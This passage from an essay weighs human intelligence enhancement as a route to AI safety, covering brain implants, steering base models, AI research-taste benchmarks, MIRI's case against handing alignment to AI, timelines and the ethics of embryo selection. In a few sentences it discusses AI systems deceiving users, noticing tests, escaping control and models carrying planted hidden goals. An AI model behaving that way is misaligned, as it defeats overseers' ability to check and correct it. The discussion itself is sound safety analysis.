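Benson-Tilsen says nobody knows what a computer connected to the brain should do with its signals to make the person better at solving new problems. He sees somewhat more hope in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons can at least learn to use each other. He guesses that a major effect would require more than a million connections, while present implants provide fewer than ten thousand.

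Musk's argument also has a gap on safety. Connecting an AI with bad goals to a person's brain would not change those goals, and it would give the AI a faster way to influence that person. The person would still think at the speed of neurons while developers kept improving the AI. A good link might help someone supervise an AI they already understood, but it would not provide that understanding.

### Steering language models

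AI tools need no surgery, and people can use them now. *Cyborgism*, a February 2023 post by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus, proposed a way for alignment researchers to use them, in the tradition of Engelbart's research programme.

The post is about base models, language models trained only to predict the next piece of text. They have no fixed character or aim. A base model will continue a conspiracy theory as readily as a physics lecture, loses the thread of long documents, and gives very different answers to slightly different prompts. AI companies saw these traits as faults and trained them away. Kees Dupuis and janus thought a researcher could exploit them, because a model that varies wildly will sometimes produce an excellent idea, and one with no memory of the last hour can look at a problem afresh.

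The human supplies the aim, the long-term memory and the contact with reality. The main example given of a suitable tool is Loom, a program that shows a model's text as a branching tree. The researcher writes an opening and has the model continue it in several ways. They discard the branches that go wrong, pick one that looks promising, perhaps rewrite a line, and generate again from there. With practice, they get better at predicting what the model will do, so they can steer it more precisely.

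The safety argument is that a base model's faults are also what keep it from being an autonomous agent, a system that pursues goals with little human help. Fixing them to get a good research assistant therefore brings dangerous agents closer. The authors also expected such assistants to become really useful only shortly before they became a threat, leaving little time to benefit from them, whereas cyborgs could start at once. They acknowledged that their plan might fail to help, or might do harm by speeding up AI research in general. People building more capable language models could also use better ways of thinking with existing ones.

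The companies built the missing pieces anyway. Models now work as agents for days at a time, and a few alignment researchers can't do much to delay such agents by declining to build them. Cyborgism's remaining claim is about method: a person steering a model closely will do better work than a model working alone. Whether that is true depends on what the person adds.

### What the human still adds

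In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of this, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried it out. Each run could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard to beat.

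Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing than those best attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. On this measure, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling roughly every 15 months.

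The experts still had some advantages over Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. They usually changed one thing at a time. Claude rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real, and tended to bundle several training runs together. The experts' habits are easy to describe, and a laboratory could probably train a model to follow them.

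Humans' advantage over AI in originality is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human solutions did either. The humans mostly combined known methods, as the better models did.

None of this directly tests cyborgism, because the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. An expert working with a model might beat either one alone. The problems were also chosen in advance and came with a quick, reliable score, whereas much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what to work on and how to recognise progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more. The sample is too small to be sure of the drop, and no human attempted that version.

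Models look weaker at judging AI safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and 60% on only 92 pairs is not far above that. Agreement with experienced researchers also matters only if they are right, and IA first starts from the suspicion that they are wrong on the hardest questions.

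### Handing alignment research to AI

If AI can plan experiments this well, it might do the alignment research too, and then nobody would need enhancing. Shortly before *Cyborgism* appeared, OpenAI published a plan along these lines, in which people would mostly oversee automated research assistants.

MIRI rejects the idea in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI argues that an AI able to solve a deep problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous. The researchers also couldn't train it specifically for alignment or check its answers, because they have no examples of correct solutions. Researchers who can't tell when their own ideas work are poorly placed to judge an AI's. The page compares today's researchers to alchemists, who reliably mistook a feeling of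 insight for knowledge of how to make gold.

Mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against part of this argument. AI systems settled famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and people used those systems without losing control of the world. So an AI doesn't always have to be dangerous to solve a problem that the best humans can't. MIRI could answer that alignment is a special case, since an AI that understands how minds acquire goals, and how people try to control them, knows much of what it would need to escape that control. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim narrower than the original.

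Checking was also much less of an obstacle. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. An AI trying to deceive its users could not get a false theorem past a sound checker, however clever it was. People only have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

In philosophy, most of the difficulty lies in meeting that last condition. Suppose an AI argues that a rational agent ought to make decisions in a certain way. A checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but philosophers mostly disagree about premises. Alignment has the same problem, because there is no accepted formal statement of what it means for an AI to pursue what its makers intend. An AI could supply a correct proof that a design meets some definition, and the design could still be disastrous if the definition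 left something out. This is close to Dai's worry about delegating philosophy.

Much alignment research lies between these extremes. For example, researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and score a method by whether it finds the goal. AI should be able to make fast progress on such work. But the score is weaker evidence that the method would work on a future system that can notice the test, so researchers would again have to judge arguments. AI might also help by turning vague questions into precise ones, as logicians and probability theorists have done. People would then have to judge only whether the precise version captures the original, which is still a philosophical task but perhaps a more manageable one.

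Enhancing humans would not entirely remove the problem of checking a proposed solution to alignment. If a group of people with IQs of 200 announced that they had solved it, hardly anyone else could follow their argument. MIRI hopes that such people would at least be good enough at catching their own rationalisations to know when they were right. Everyone else would have to take their word for it, but they would be trusting other humans, whose motives they have some practice in judging.

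## Would enhancement come in time, and would it lower the risk?

Genetic methods could bring the largest gains, but the people they produce would have to grow up before they could do research. In *New cause area*, a March 2026 post, Benson-Tilsen urged the effective altruism movement to fund human enhancement. One commenter estimated that it would take 20 to 25 years from birth to active research. Benson-Tilsen thought 15 to 20 was possible, because von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20.

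Someone also has to make the technology work first. In the comments under another of his posts, *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA is human intelligence amplification), Benson-Tilsen guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. If somebody spent that money now, the first enhanced researchers would start work between about 2046 and 2056. Another commenter expected the whole process to take around 50 years, because a lightly modified first generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone tried bigger changes in a second.

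Most AI forecasts give shorter timelines. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) reports a poll of most of MIRI's researchers from autumn 2023. Their median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. That is 2032, about when the first enhanced children might be born. The commenter who expected enhancement to take 50 years expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that. AI progress since the poll gives little reason to push these dates back.

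### Halting AI first

One answer is to halt AI development until enhancement is ready. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that waiting for enhanced humans would help only in a small range of scenarios, because AI would probably arrive first. A halt would widen that range by delaying AI. He came to support one after losing hope in alignment research. MIRI had worked on mathematical foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

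*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay for TIME, called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He was tempted to exempt AIs trained only on biology, but would have dropped the exemption at once if it complicated matters. When an interviewer asked what the plan was after a halt, he said he hoped for human intelligence enhancement. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered humans, which leaves enhancing people who are already alive.

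By January 2024 MIRI had made an international halt to AI development its first objective. In a footnote to its strategy update, MIRI says Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather enhance people first, for example by uploading (brain emulation), and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Soares also favoured this order because he thought regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI, whereas enhancement is far less risky and its success is easier to recognise.

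Enhancement had little place in the public campaign that followed. MIRI's communications strategy of May 2024 had a single objective, a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, and did not mention enhancement. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI wanted a halt long enough "for the world to find some realistic path forward", but did not specify the path.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI presents enhancement as the most promising of several options worth funding during a shutdown, but insists that it cannot work alongside an AI race. MIRI argues that even if narrow AI tools for biology produced people well beyond Einstein's level, those people would need years or decades to solve alignment and would lose the race to companies that skipped the problem. MIRI also asks people who dislike enhancement to support the shutdown anyway and argue about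 enhancement later.

Under this reply, enhancement would come in time only if AI development were halted, perhaps for 30 to 50 years if the enhancement relied on genetics. No agreement on such a halt exists in late 2026. Benson-Tilsen, who also wants a halt, explains in *HIA and X-risk part 2* why it might fail to stop some research. He separates "Red" research, the huge training runs that scale up proven ideas, from "Blue" research, the search for new ones. Inspectors can find the large data centres used for Red research by their chips, heat and power use. Blue research is harder to detect because it needs only ordinary computers and conversation, and over the long run it does the most to bring AGI closer.

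A halt that did last would also give unenhanced people more time, and they might solve alignment without enhancement. One commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought technical alignment could be solved within ten years, since only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists of the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest, until Einstein dropped that assumption. MIRI's supplement instead cites Einstein as an example of the rare mind that can reach the right theory from faint evidence, and MIRI hopes for people one or two steps beyond him. His case supports the commenter's view that an unenhanced person can make such a breakthrough, but also MIRI's view that this seldom happens. Physicists could also be wrong about the ether for decades without disaster.

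### What a few years are worth

Benson-Tilsen's own answer to the timing objection doesn't require a halt. In *New cause area* he argues that nobody should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. His main reason is that AI systems have gained most of their abilities by imitating human work, and still lag well behind people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. That reason is harder to defend after the mathematical results of 2026, because imitation alone can't explain a proof that no human had found.

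His other argument holds even if AGI is probably close. Suppose enhanced people would end the danger in 50 years, extra money today would cut that to 40, and AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until then.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait for AGI | Chance of no AGI by year 40 | Chance of no AGI by year 50 | Gain from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |
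| 5% | 14 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |

Even if the median wait is only seven years, the earlier date cuts the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, which is a great deal for a small field to achieve. By the same reasoning, bringing enhancement forward by a year is worth as much as extending a halt by a year.

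Two assumptions in the table make the case for enhancement look stronger than it is. The first is that enhancement is certain to end the danger. Anyone who gives it a one in five chance of doing so would need to divide the gains by five. The second is that the yearly chance of AGI being built never rises. In the 10% row, the entire gain comes from the 1.5% of futures in which nobody has built AGI for 40 years, and someone who expects AI to keep accelerating will think such futures even less likely. Benson-Tilsen still thinks an extra dollar does much more good spent on enhancement or on a ban than on alignment research, a judgement he calls controversial.

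### Faster at what?

Even if enhancement came in time, it would not help if it also brought AI forward and nothing else improved. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than whether they arrive, so people should try to delay dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones. He expected enhancement to speed up technology in general, including AI, as Byrnes later did.

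He distinguished state risks, which grow with the time spent in a dangerous condition such as a world full of nuclear weapons, from step risks, which come from a single transition such as the first superintelligence. Faster progress reduces exposure to state risks but leaves fewer years to prepare for superintelligence. But people have to work out how to control a superintelligence mostly by reasoning in advance, since they can't learn by failing, and greater intelligence should help more with this than with ordinary engineering. Enhancement could therefore hasten superintelligence and still improve the odds of handling it.

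Benson-Tilsen reaches a similar view in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, reasoning that good outcomes generally need more ideas than bad ones. For example, an untrained person with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build any AGI can also fail, learn and try again, whereas people trying to build a safe one may get only one attempt. Ideas come from brainpower, so more of it should favour the people trying to build safe AGI.

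He also applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed as a check on bias towards the status quo. He argues that making everyone less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. The first premise is doubtful, and it conflicts with Dai's inverted U, in which the least able builders are harmless. A less intelligent humanity might be safer from AI for a long time, though much worse off in every other way.

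Other arguments in part 1 concern motives. A world with millions of geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AGI, and AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people clearly smarter than they are. Smarter leaders of AI projects might see the danger on their own, though he grants that very intelligent people can deceive themselves when it suits them. A commenter on *New cause area* doubted that having more geniuses would weaken the motive to build AGI, because companies are pursuing it in the belief that it will be cheaper and easier to control than any human genius, and will arrive much sooner.

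In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen tries to argue against his own position. He doesn't believe everything in the argument, but says parts of it give him pause. He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, since restricting it to the well-intentioned seems unfair and unworkable. AI developers would then be free to use their money and prestige to recruit enhanced people. The developers might also hurry for fear that enhanced people would overtake them.

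Benson-Tilsen's most serious argument is that alignment research makes poorer use of talent than AI development does. People improving an AI system can run an experiment, see whether it worked and combine the result with other people's methods, and many can do this in parallel. Alignment researchers lack the system they most need to study, and they often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions fails. Newcomers must absorb those lessons before they can contribute. Alignment also depends more on patience, humility and other traits that are less closely correlated with IQ. Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment gains mainly from extremely intelligent people, while AI development also gains from people who are only fairly intelligent.

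The size of the enhancement therefore matters. The figures below assume a million children whose IQs are normally distributed with the usual standard deviation of 15.

| Average IQ | Children above 130 | Children above 175 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22,800 | 0.3 |
| 115 | 159,000 | 32 |
| 145 | 841,000 | 22,800 |

Raising average IQ by 15 points adds about 136,000 people capable of ordinary AI research and about 30 who might transform alignment. Raising it by 45 points adds thousands who might transform alignment. Since the early products will be weak, a widely available technology could strengthen AI development first and benefit safety a generation later.

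Enhancement might do little for political control of AI at either stage. Such control takes legwork, time for legislators to absorb the danger, and victory over lobbyists, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that a lack of ideas is the main obstacle to any of these. If developers speed up and regulators don't, developers may eventually be able to evade the rules altogether. Benson-Tilsen's answer, from part 1, is that designing better institutions is itself a hard intellectual problem. That is true, but the benefit would come in the long run, and developers could evade the rules before then.

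### Intelligence without judgement

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* raised a doubt that Benson-Tilsen calls probably his most important point of uncertainty. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (later revised to between one and eight million). Almost all of them, the commenter argued, including the mathematician Terence Tao, aren't trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago they might not have heard of the risk, but that no longer explains their inaction. So perhaps strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement would create new strategic problems without fixing humanity's worst weakness.

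The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the share of very intelligent people who work on AI safety can be small and still be much larger than the share of everyone else. Suppose that 3,000 people work on AI safety and 1,000 of them have IQs above 145. That would be one in 11,000 people with IQs that high, compared with one in four million of everyone else, which is a very strong association. At that rate, though, a programme that produced 100,000 more people with such IQs would add only about nine safety researchers.

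Benson-Tilsen replied that he still expected enhancement to prove valuable, but that the doubt adds to the case for influencing other traits, through good parenting or perhaps genetics, and for improving the intellectual culture in which enhanced children would grow up. In the post itself, he illustrates the worry with a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength, and who might do little damage if given an adult's self-control as well. Another commenter pointed out that geneticists can't find variants to select for wisdom because nobody has a test of it comparable to an IQ test. The best available substitute is to have enough people become very intelligent that some will happen to be wise too.

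### The values of enhanced people

MIRI is less worried about motives. Humans come "pre-aligned", according to the supplement, because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else, and modestly enhanced people would keep the same brain architecture and emotions. MIRI's conditions are that the people should already be visibly altruistic, their intelligence should rise only slowly, and they should work in an institution with well-designed incentives. It accepts that a group tasked with building superintelligence might try to seize power, but considers that problem more manageable than an AI with alien drives.

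The conditions don't fit every method. Nobody can check an embryo for visible altruism. Uploading, the example in the 2024 strategy, hardly counts as modest, and Yudkowsky himself warned in 2008 that a brain pushed far from its natural design might go insane. Values could also drift less noticeably, as people with unusual minds grow up among few equals and stop caring what others think. Benson-Tilsen worries that a close-knit first cohort would make the same mistakes and that society would trust them too much. A commenter on *New cause area* thought that children whose rich, driven parents had told them from birth that they were superior "don't sound immune to" alignment problems either.

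MIRI distrusts trained AIs partly because nobody can read their goals from their internal workings, but nobody can read an enhanced brain's goals that way either. A critic could fairly ask why good behaviour should reassure us about the brain and not about the AI. The best answer is that billions of people have had human brains, so we know roughly how often they turn out cruel or treacherous, whereas an AI can imitate human behaviour through a completely different mechanism. That answer is strong for a person of IQ 160 but gets weaker as enhancement moves beyond anyone who has ever lived. Mistakes would at least be easier to survive with enhanced people, because they think at the speed of neurons, can't make copies of themselves and need other people's cooperation.

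Another commenter on the same post proposed offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted a moral upgrade, such as greater empathy, but admitted it was unclear who would define moral improvement. Geneticists can't yet offer the moral upgrade, so adopting the proposal would mean waiting to offer the cognitive one.

### What the children are owed

Every genetic route involves taking risks with someone who can't agree to them. A commenter on *New cause area* feared that selecting for IQ would also produce more introversion and conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. Benson-Tilsen replied that intelligence correlates slightly with autism but tends to correlate negatively with other mental disorders, and that parents could select against those risks at the same time. This is reassuring about small changes within the normal range, but the first strongly enhanced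 children would be experiments, and a serious defect might not show until adulthood.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is the right test. Julian Savulescu argues that parents have good reason to choose, among their possible children, the one likely to have the best life, and that this includes choosing for intelligence. Jürgen Habermas objected that people whose parents designed their traits may not be able to see their lives as their own. Michael Sandel fears that parents who choose a child's talents will lose the ability to accept children as they come. Benson-Tilsen prefers to start with wide freedom and let later generations correct it, since a society that forbids a choice never learns how it would have gone. Under that method, mistakes are discovered through the children they harm. One commenter suggested instead enhancing adults, who can decide for themselves, and Benson-Tilsen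 agreed that this would be better if anyone knew how to do it.

IA first makes the consent problem more serious, because its supporters want these children for a purpose. The children might feel pressed into a career in AI safety from early childhood. Benson-Tilsen tries to separate his motive from the case for reprogenetics. He says openly that he wants to reduce the risk from AI, but he also wants reprogenetics to be justifiable by its benefits to the children and to society, even for someone who dismisses that risk. If parents and laboratories respect this separation, the children have no obligation to the plan, and its supporters have to accept that most of them may choose other work.

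One commenter on *New cause area* saw the subject as eugenics and thought that even discussing it drives away people from groups that eugenicists persecuted. Benson-Tilsen answered that he opposes paying or pressuring anyone to have or not have children, and wants to offer tools to individual couples. Another commenter said that good intentions aren't enough, because inventors don't control how governments use a technology, and groups that regard others as genetically inferior have a record of atrocities. Benson-Tilsen expects enhanced children to vary too much to form a distinct class, and notes that dictators could already force IVF and genetic testing on their subjects but, as far as he knows, don't. Dictators have had little to gain from doing so, but better genetic predictions would change that. Benson-Tilsen would oppose any work on a genetic score for obedience.

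Unequal access may be temporary, since Benson-Tilsen expects prices to fall sharply after a decade or two, as they did for cars and computers. But that decade or two is the important period for IA first, and the people enhanced then would come mostly from rich families. One commenter proposed removing lead from the environment as a fairer way to raise intelligence, claiming that it costs less than $1 per IQ point. Benson-Tilsen supports this but wants many more people at the very top, and lead removal can't be repeated for further gains.

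The law is another obstacle, especially for editing. In the United States, a clause in yearly spending laws, first passed in 2015, stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create embryos with heritable changes. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention forbids such changes in the countries that have ratified it. A Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison for three years in 2019 after he announced the birth of gene-edited twins. American clinics may select embryos freely, but selection is the weakest method. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggested developing the stronger methods in a small, permissive country such as Singapore or Costa Rica. That might save years but leave the children most at risk with weaker protection.
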